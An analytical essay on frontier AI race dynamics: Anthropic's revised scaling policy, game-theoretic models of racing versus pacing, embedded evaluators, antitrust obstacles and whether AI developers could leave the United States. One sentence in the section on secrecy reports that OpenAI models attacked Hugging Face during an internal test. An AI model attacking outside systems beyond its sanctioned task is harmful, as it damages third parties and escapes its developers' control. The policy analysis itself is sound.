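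OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these for outsiders to check because its trigger is a release. Anthropic's 2025 footnote allowed it to act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, which outsiders would struggle to verify.

Such clauses have an obvious justification, since a company that can never respond to its competitors may refuse to make any promise. Holden Karnofsky had already suggested escape clauses for this reason in his 2024 primer on if-then commitments. But the clauses also make each company's promise depend on what the others do. If one developer lowers its safeguards, the others may have grounds to lower theirs, and each can truthfully say that it added little to a risk that already existed. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective limits this somewhat, unlike a clause that allows a company to match the least careful developer.

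### A race in which both players expect to lose

A model by David Tan, a finance researcher, puts the first view in mathematical form. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, no matter who deployed it. The expected payoffs are

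leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1−π)D.

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1−π)D, is the same for both. A player choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it, however large it is. If S is less than a half, leading is better than following when V is above I/((1−2S)π). But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π). When the prize lies between these two values, the players are in what Tan calls the "suicide region":

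I/((1−2S)π) < V < (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π).

Here a player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose even more if the other player deploys first.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. The suicide region, the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss, then runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the prize is 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40. Both would do better if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If each player loses 400 in a catastrophe, the expected losses rise to 58 and 80. The difference is still 22, so the incentive to go first is unchanged. The worse catastrophe also widens the suicide region, which now extends to 112.5.

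The incentive is even stronger for a player who trusts itself more than its rival. If it thinks the rival's system would be safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, its expected loss from following is 60 in the original example. It would then prefer to lead even if the prize were worth nothing, because its expected loss from leading would be only 50. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, so it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The people who worry most about AI therefore have the strongest reason to race if they also think their rivals are careless.

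The result depends on what a player who waits expects the other to do. Tan compares leading with following, assuming that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. If both could count on each other to wait, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than losing 18, so neither would want to go first. Tan discusses a related model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable when the harm from dangerous AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each player has to assume the other is accelerating.

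This is a reasonable assumption about a rival who has promised nothing, but less so about rivals who have made promises and can check that the others are keeping them. Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In the example, however, both players will wait under the same payoffs if they have good reason to believe each other. The model therefore supports the claim that restraint fails while rivals are free, but doesn't show that it would fail among rivals who had credibly agreed to it.

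Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets at least four-ninths of the prize. A smaller share doesn't necessarily help much. At 30%, the region moves up to between about 31 and 89 and becomes slightly wider. Tan proposes that the players share the gains through a "windfall clause", and that the leader put up money that it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The liability would have to be twice D for the second measure alone to make the leader as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, though a smaller sum would still discourage deployment.

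Coming second might not be so bad. Several companies sell frontier models today, and those a few months behind still have customers. Tan expects AGI to be different because it would give its owner decisive economic and military power. If that is wrong, companies can tolerate being late more often than they can in the model.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because winning would be worth as much as before. OpenAI and Anthropic halted training in 2026 after security incidents involving their own models, which is some evidence against this prediction. But the halts lasted only weeks, and a company could accept that much delay without expecting to lose the race.

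### Had Anthropic been bound?

Critics' first objection to version 3.0 is that it broke expectations Anthropic had created. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government after the first policy came out, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The 2025 version opened with a similar promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception for when competitors were careless was in a footnote near the end of the main text, attached to a sentence about how the policy could change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

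Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and the first version did provide for updates. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. Removing the promise to pause was a much bigger change. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to Anthropic, agree that it gave the impression it was bound by the policy and failed to correct people who believed this.

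While the promise was in force, people inside Anthropic evidently treated the policy as a reason to act. To comply with it, the company built classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. In May 2025 it also activated stricter safeguards without being sure that its models required them. Other critics go further and argue that a company that drops a promise when it becomes burdensome was never committed to it, but that is too strong as a description of what happened.

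On the other hand, Anthropic writes that it could introduce those safeguards at reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the cost might have been prohibitive. We should expect this from a promise that no outside party enforces. Such a promise is weakest when keeping it would cost the most, and that is the case in which people were relying on this one to stop a dangerous model.

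### Honesty or an excuse

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new policy, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. They became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid pausing, which would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

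The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop may be more candid about it. But the public may take less notice of such a report. Williams and Freund expect that deploying a model in breach of the old promise would have caused a scandal and possibly government intervention, but they don't expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

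Their preferred option still leaves a temptation to exaggerate, because Anthropic can defend a dangerous model by arguing that others are just as dangerous. It has to disclose more when it does so, but it writes the reports, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The new policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals.

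Anthropic has since revised these arrangements several times. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it limited access to the complete Risk Reports, previously open to all staff with ordinary clearance, to a group of at least 200 employees. The rest receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic also reworded its definition of a highly capable model twice in less than five months, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. The definition matters because some of its remaining promises to delay apply only to such models.

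Claims about rivals are even harder to check than claims about a company's own models. A developer can study the models its competitors have released, but it knows little about those they are still training or using internally. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply, and will have to use its judgement. Outsiders know even less. A company that wants to go ahead can choose to believe the worst about its rivals, and they can do the same.

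Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They accept that the collective action problem is real, but think this means Anthropic should be doing more to get strong rules for everyone. They say Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, considers sufficient regulation unlikely. They recognise that the political climate makes regulation difficult, but still think Anthropic is doing less than its own reasoning calls for.

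After giving up the promise, Anthropic still left open the possibility of pausing. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover, and in the July version it says it will "strongly consider" pausing. It then went ahead with the November delay, although its competitors had not agreed to do the same. This counts against the claim that no company will slow down while its rivals are free. It fits better with the narrower claim that a company may accept a delay whose cost it can estimate but won't promise in advance to stop for as long as safety requires.

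### Is the race a good reason to give up safeguards?

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, disputes the reasoning as it applies to countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri argues that governments have been weakening AI oversight in the hope of a lasting lead, which they can't get because capabilities spread too quickly. A country that removes its safeguards gains a few months at most before its rivals have the same systems and the same reason to remove theirs. Abiri also thinks good regulation can help an industry by making the rules predictable.

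The argument applies to companies too. If a lead lasts only a few months, a company gains very little by abandoning safeguards to win one, and it has a good chance of catching up if it falls behind. But rivals can also quickly catch up with a company that pauses alone, so its pause gives everyone else little time. Abiri's point is most persuasive against cutting safeguards to get ahead, and less persuasive against Anthropic's claim that stopping alone would achieve little, which rests on the same observation about how fast rivals move.

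## The case that companies can restrain one another without a regulator

The second view is that companies can restrain one another. They would all suffer from a catastrophe, they can watch one another to some extent, and each can promise to go slowly for as long as the others do. A company that breaks such a promise gains little if its rivals notice and speed up too. Under the right conditions, that may be enough to keep them all at a safe pace.

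The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the strongest formal argument for this view in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention, and find that it depends mainly on how great the danger is and how soon each firm can see what the other is doing.

### A race against a moving threshold

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A firm that pauses keeps the capability it has and can start again at any time. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm.

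A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of the threshold. Stopping doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until it catches up.

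Each firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is greater than β. A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always move at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at rate g. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader slows down or stops, sometimes after going a little further.

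A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by abandoning it while the other keeps to it. Of racing and permanent pacing, only racing is an equilibrium at low hazards, both are at intermediate hazards, and only pacing is at high hazards.

### Firms that prefer pacing may still race

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race for ever, their profits grow at a rate of α−β, and racing is worth 1/(r − (α−β) + λ) for each unit of current profit. If both pace, profits grow only g times as fast but there is no danger, so pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)). Both firms prefer pacing, or are indifferent, when

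λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

The left side is the hazard they avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, r is 0.3 and g is 0.5, with time measured in years. The firms prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 10% a year. At 15%, pacing is worth five times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing is worth four times that profit.

Yet at a 15% hazard, racing is still an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows from full speed to g, its own profit grows more slowly by (1−g)α, or 25% a year. That loss outweighs the benefit of avoiding the 15% hazard, which would return anyway once the rival caught up. If both firms slow down, each also avoids some of the harm from the other's progress, worth (1−g)β, or 15% a year, so the net cost is only 10% a year.

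The equilibrium cutoffs in the example are therefore hazards of 10% and 25%. The lower cutoff, (1−g)(α−β), is also the hazard above which both firms prefer pacing. Below it, either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so an agreement to pace would collapse. Above the upper cutoff, (1−g)α, a leader would slow down even if its rival never would. Between the two, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If the hazard varies with the distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying one does.

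The expectations needn't be very optimistic. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader gets 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing, and 0.3396 by waiting for a rival that catches up and then races on. By their formulas, the leader would get about 0.370 if the rival caught up and then joined it in pacing. The leader should therefore wait if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join it.

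Several things favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the constant-hazard example, the cutoffs fall to 4% and 10%, and a hazard of 15% is enough to rule out racing. If the hazard grows during the race, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years. Stronger rivalry (a higher β) lowers the first cutoff but not the second, so it makes a joint slowdown more attractive without making it any safer to slow down first.

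If safety is already far behind, the firms keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. An agreement that would have held early in a race may therefore be impossible later.

A simple threat can support pacing. Both firms pace until one stops, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. But the firms may find a more profitable way to cooperate. In the example, at a hazard of 15%, both can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns developing beyond the threshold and accept some risk of disaster.

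### What a rival can't see

So far each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead of (1−g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap.

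At intermediate hazards, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest lag two firms can tolerate is about 1.8 years at a hazard of 15% but only four months at 11%. Once the hazard reaches 25%, they can keep pacing however long the lag is. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

This version assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. In 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test attacked Hugging Face, which shows that danger can come earlier. That should discourage secret racing somewhat, since the firm would run the risk before earning anything. But an internal model that speeds up research could give the cheat a much larger lead than (1−g)L. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing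 ability to build the next generation of AI. If so, even a short lag could matter a great deal.

### A third firm that never agreed

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and no newcomers, so any claim about a third firm is an inference from the model, not one of their findings. If a third firm always raced and was level with the other two, it would set the frontier, and the hazard would be the same whether or not the other two paced. By pacing, they would give up growth without gaining any safety, so they would race too, however high the hazard.

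If the third firm starts behind, the other two can keep the frontier at the threshold until it catches up. With g at 0.5, a firm that is six months behind at full speed needs a year to catch up. If the hazard is constant and at least (1−g)(α−β), the two leaders still prefer to pace during that year, because the third firm's progress hurts them equally whether or not they pace.

But their restraint now has an end date. If they can't see each other's internal work, each will be tempted to race secretly just before the end, when the only punishment is a race that is about to start anyway. Each can foresee this and start a little earlier, then earlier still by the same reasoning, until no restraint is left. A distant third firm therefore shortens the pause, and may prevent it if the leaders can't monitor each other well.

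The third firm may also have its own reasons to slow down. Once it takes the lead, it faces the leader's choice, and it will pace if it wants profit and thinks the hazard is above (1−g)α. The greatest threat is a firm, whether the third or one of the first two, that doesn't believe in the danger. In the example, a firm that puts the hazard at 5% a year will race whatever its rival promises, even if the true figure is 20%. This problem doesn't arise in the model because it assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross.

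The model also leaves out the possibility that staff will move. Its firms can pause for years and resume with everything they had. A real company could lose researchers during a pause, and if they joined the third firm or founded a new one, that firm would catch up sooner.

### Pledges with penalties

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a breach only by racing, which also hurts the firm that punishes. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties aimed at the offender. In its evolutionary model, developers compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of successful developers.

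Each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and goes at speed 1, while unsafe work goes at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that worked unsafely may have a disaster and lose everything. Suppose s is 1.5. If the probability of disaster is below a third, two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones. If it is above about 78%, developers learn to work safely without any help. Between these values, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones, but the population drifts towards unsafe work because an unsafe developer usually beats a safe one.

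Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to work safely before the race begins. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. Anyone may refuse and work unsafely without penalty, but a developer that pledges and then cheats loses speed. Either the partner imposes this penalty, which also slows the partner, or an institution outside the race does. In one version where the partner imposes it, the cheat's speed falls by 1 and the partner's by 0.3.

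The pledges work partly because a developer willing to pledge works unsafely if the other refuses, so those who refuse can't take advantage of it. The penalty also removes the advantage of pledging dishonestly. With either kind of sanction, pledges led to safer conduct in the middle range of danger than punishment alone. They also left developers free to take risks when the danger was low, whereas penalties for all unsafe work discouraged even the risks that were worth taking. Peer punishment has a weakness, because some developers keep their own pledges but leave others to punish cheats.

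The result depends on assumptions that fit catastrophic risk badly. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but harms nobody else, so the benefit to "society" is just the benefit to the developers. A 30% risk may be good for everyone under that assumption, but it would not be if the disaster killed bystanders. The developers also race in pairs, so two that have pledged never have to worry about a third that hasn't.

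The penalty must also slow down a company that cheats. An AI company usually can't do this to a competitor, although a chip supplier might be able to. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations as possible outside institutions. Companies would join voluntarily, but a body that could then slow their research without their consent is close to being a regulator.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

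When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it kept three narrower promises in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy that depend on competitors. Together they resemble a strategy in one of these models.

The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In doing so, it would act much like Fudenberg and Koh's leader, who waits while the follower catches up.

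The second, the promise to match competitors' standard of safety, applies if every developer with highly capable models can show that it has contained the risk. The third applies if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

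These promises don't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies have highly capable models and just one of them can't show that its models are safe. Under its policy, Anthropic would then strongly consider pausing, but it has not promised to delay. In the three-firm example, this is the case where an unbound rival is level with the others.

The burden of proof also differs from the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms pace until they see a breach. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors takes effect only after strong evidence that all of them are being careful. If every company made only this promise, they could all wait for someone else to be careful first, or they could all be careful, since each would then have to match the rest. Like an intermediate hazard, the promise makes restraint possible but doesn't make it likely.

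Even Anthropic's side of the condition is difficult to check. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

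In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company and outside evaluators with extensive access to its data can read the evidence differently, a competitor without that access will find it much harder to tell whether a threshold has been crossed.

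Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The first promise also depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which is unlikely if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates. The second depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan to provide some of the missing evidence and bring in the missing parties. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the simple ones of the time. They can learn far more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he claims g is now high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

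The first step is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access like that of its employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and by November Amodei had reported that evaluators had begun work there.

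Fudenberg and Koh mention the same idea as a way to help rivals learn sooner about a company's internal progress. An evaluator at Anthropic, however, tells Anthropic nothing about OpenAI. A company that admits evaluators can reassure its rivals, but it can't be reassured about them in this way until they do the same.

The evaluators' reports must also be convincing without giving away trade secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competitors must therefore trust METR about much of it. That may be enough to check a simple promise, such as not training a model before a certain date, but it is less satisfactory for a judgement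 about which METR and Anthropic's own researchers are both very uncertain.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as the democracies can verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls while pursuing cooperation with China. Amodei writes that the steps needn't happen strictly in order.

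Companies can take only the first step entirely by themselves. Amodei has more faith than most in what they can achieve by example, but he sees a tension in his "Race to the Top", which works best for a company that is ahead, even though being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience of competitors taking an interest in a practice once recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. This makes it plausible that competitors would copy practices that are fairly easy to copy, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to copy a long delay, because another company's delay gives them an immediate chance to get ahead. By November Amodei was calling for legislation that would include both embedded evaluators and speed limits.

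### What rival leaders agreed to

Competitors' first reactions were warm. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

Musk's post endorsed Amodei's concern, and Altman's remark described a decision that OpenAI had yet to make. Neither was a promise to admit evaluators, accept a speed limit or wait for anyone else. OpenAI had just delayed a model to strengthen its safeguards. That is better evidence of restraint than a statement of support, but OpenAI had not made the delay conditional on what its competitors did.

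The White House accord, which six companies signed later that month, went further on oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei thinks it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. None of these measures limits how fast a company may advance. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The leaders had therefore publicly supported the general idea of pacing and signed on to some of the monitoring, but they had not agreed on a pace.

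### Where competition law gets in the way

There may be a legal reason for this. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. European Union law expressly covers agreements that limit or control technical development, with exceptions for some that benefit consumers. A pact among AI companies to release or train models more slowly could fall under either law.

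An agreement between companies to slow AI development may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and that such arguments were for Congress. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

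The law allows a company to pause on its own, publish its safety tests and admit evaluators. Companies may also lobby together for regulation, and they can often develop technical safety standards together if they don't use the standards to shut out competitors or divide the market. The legality of public promises that depend on what rivals do is less clear. Appendix A is mostly about safeguards, but a company that announced it would delay its next model if its competitors delayed theirs might seem to be inviting them to collude.

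Cartels, like the pacing arrangements in Fudenberg and Koh's model, last longer when members can monitor one another and punish those who cheat. Competition authorities have therefore learned to distrust such arrangements, however the agreement is worded. Peer punishment of the kind that Han and colleagues describe could be an illegal boycott if several companies organised it together. An independent evaluator helps with the monitoring because it can confirm that a company is keeping its word without passing the company's plans to rivals.

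The authorities would also have grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A uniform speed limit would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, whereas pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model lets the follower go at full speed until it catches up. An agreement that let weaker competitors catch up would be easier to defend as a safety measure, but the leader would have to give up its lead. The companies would probably need a law that exempts any pact restricting development directly, or a government that imposes the limit itself.

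## The case that governments can stop developers from moving away

A government could impose the limits that companies may not lawfully agree on among themselves. On the third view, companies would find it harder to escape those limits by moving to another country than critics usually suggest. A frontier developer depends on things that its home government can keep in the country, and a law can apply to a company wherever it has its head office.

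### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, makes the argument in most detail. The essay is about a company that wants to escape the US government's influence altogether and must therefore move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. A company that changed its address but kept renting American data centres would still be subject to that influence.

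The president can issue an executive order to stop a developer from taking its AI chips abroad. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. A developer that moved would also struggle to replace the chips it left behind, because the government can threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplies it. This is probably the strongest step in the argument, since Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

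For money and intellectual property, Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that moved would have to deal with foreign banks and landlords, so the act could reach it even if it had no chips to export. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress, and people who defy them can go to prison.

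The emergency powers are easier to challenge in court than the export controls. They require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and an American company opening an office in Toronto is hard to describe as one. The act also exempts information and informational materials, which is partly why federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A departing company would surely argue that model weights are information. Redwood thinks the tariff ruling makes little difference, because tariffs are taxes and a ban on a transaction is not. Even if the company won, a freeze on its accounts during the lawsuit could ruin it, because it has to pay for data centres every month.

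It is hard to imagine a frontier company leaving in secret. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to coordinate, and Redwood points out that the company would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Smugglers do get many chips past export controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) But those chips travelled in many shipments over several years, while a frontier company's chips sit in a few well-known buildings.

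Most of the data centres that AI developers use belong to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. These suppliers would stay behind, and they would face penalties if they helped a customer leave illegally, as would shipping firms and advisers. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States, so the departing company might struggle even to pay salaries. It would also lose American investors. In the discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the forum LessWrong, one reader cited Crunchbase data that put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

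Redwood accepts that individual researchers could leave, but doubts that their knowledge alone would be enough to compete. It concludes that a company that left would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. That exception may matter if AI takes over most AI research, because a company with a very large lead might then need fewer of the people and suppliers it left behind.

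### A willing president and a slow departure

All of these powers require a president who is willing to use them. Redwood expects he would be, because the departure of a leading AI company would be a political shock, as if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called dominance in AI a national security imperative, and the United States has pressured allies before, for example to enforce chip restrictions against China.

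Readers on LessWrong objected that the same government was letting Nvidia sell chips to China. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, and a rule put this into effect in January. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Redwood replies that chip sales earn American companies money, and the government can stop them if AI becomes more strategically important, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. This is a good reason to expect more resistance to a departure than to chip sales. But a president might let a company go if he disliked it, or if its new host offered something he wanted.

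Stopping a company from leaving does not make it keep its promises, either. In the worked example, a government that blocks departure lowers w, the payoff from leaving. But if nobody at home punishes a breach, the company can break its promise and stay.

A government that can stop developers from moving away can also stop those that want to be more careful than it is. Redwood's examples of why a developer might want to leave include the misuse of government power and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over how the military could use Anthropic's models. If a government pressed a developer to drop a safeguard, it would have more leverage if it could also block the developer from leaving.

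A gradual move is harder to stop than a sudden one because each step could look like ordinary business. Redwood expects a backlash to a gradual move too, and notes that a company would still have to disentangle itself from American banks and cloud providers. In a discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, a speaker lists reasons why American developers might build data centres abroad, including speed, local opposition at home and the risk of depending on one country. The speaker adds that they can do this only if it doesn't slow them down.

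A developer that put a third of its new data centres abroad every year would have a much better outside option after several years, even though no single data centre would justify declaring an emergency. One LessWrong reader similarly argued that over two years or more, where companies install new chips matters more than where existing chips are. A government that wants to prevent this has to set limits before any developer tries to leave. The Biden administration did so in January 2025 with a rule that, among other things, required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

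Small threats may also be more effective than big ones. A company that can't credibly threaten to leave the country can still tell a state that it will build its next data centre elsewhere. The company would lose little by doing so, while the state would lose substantial tax revenue and many jobs. Redwood's argument that companies can't threaten relocation to gain leverage therefore applies much less to decisions about where to expand than to leaving the country entirely.

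### Where the compute is and who can reach it

A departing company would also need access to compute in its new location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips made in China. Ownership is also concentrated. According to another Epoch AI estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

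An American developer that moved to China would have to compete with Chinese developers for scarce chips. In November 2026 Epoch compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers had brought about eight times Horinger's present capacity into China by the end of 2025.

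Other destinations have more American chips, but American companies often operate them. A state normally has authority over what happens on its territory, and under international law it may also claim authority over its nationals abroad, including its companies. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Norway, both Norway and the United States may have a claim to regulate what happens there.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, measured how often American companies operate data centres abroad. They searched 193 countries and collected data on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. For each project, they recorded who ran the data centre or provided its cloud services. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by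 number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value.

The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. American companies operated about three-quarters of the rest, by value. These figures are rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before some of the largest recent projects, and investment is only a proxy for computing power. The researchers began their search by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects" in each country, which may have missed purely commercial ones. China appears to publish less about its projects, so its share is probably understated.

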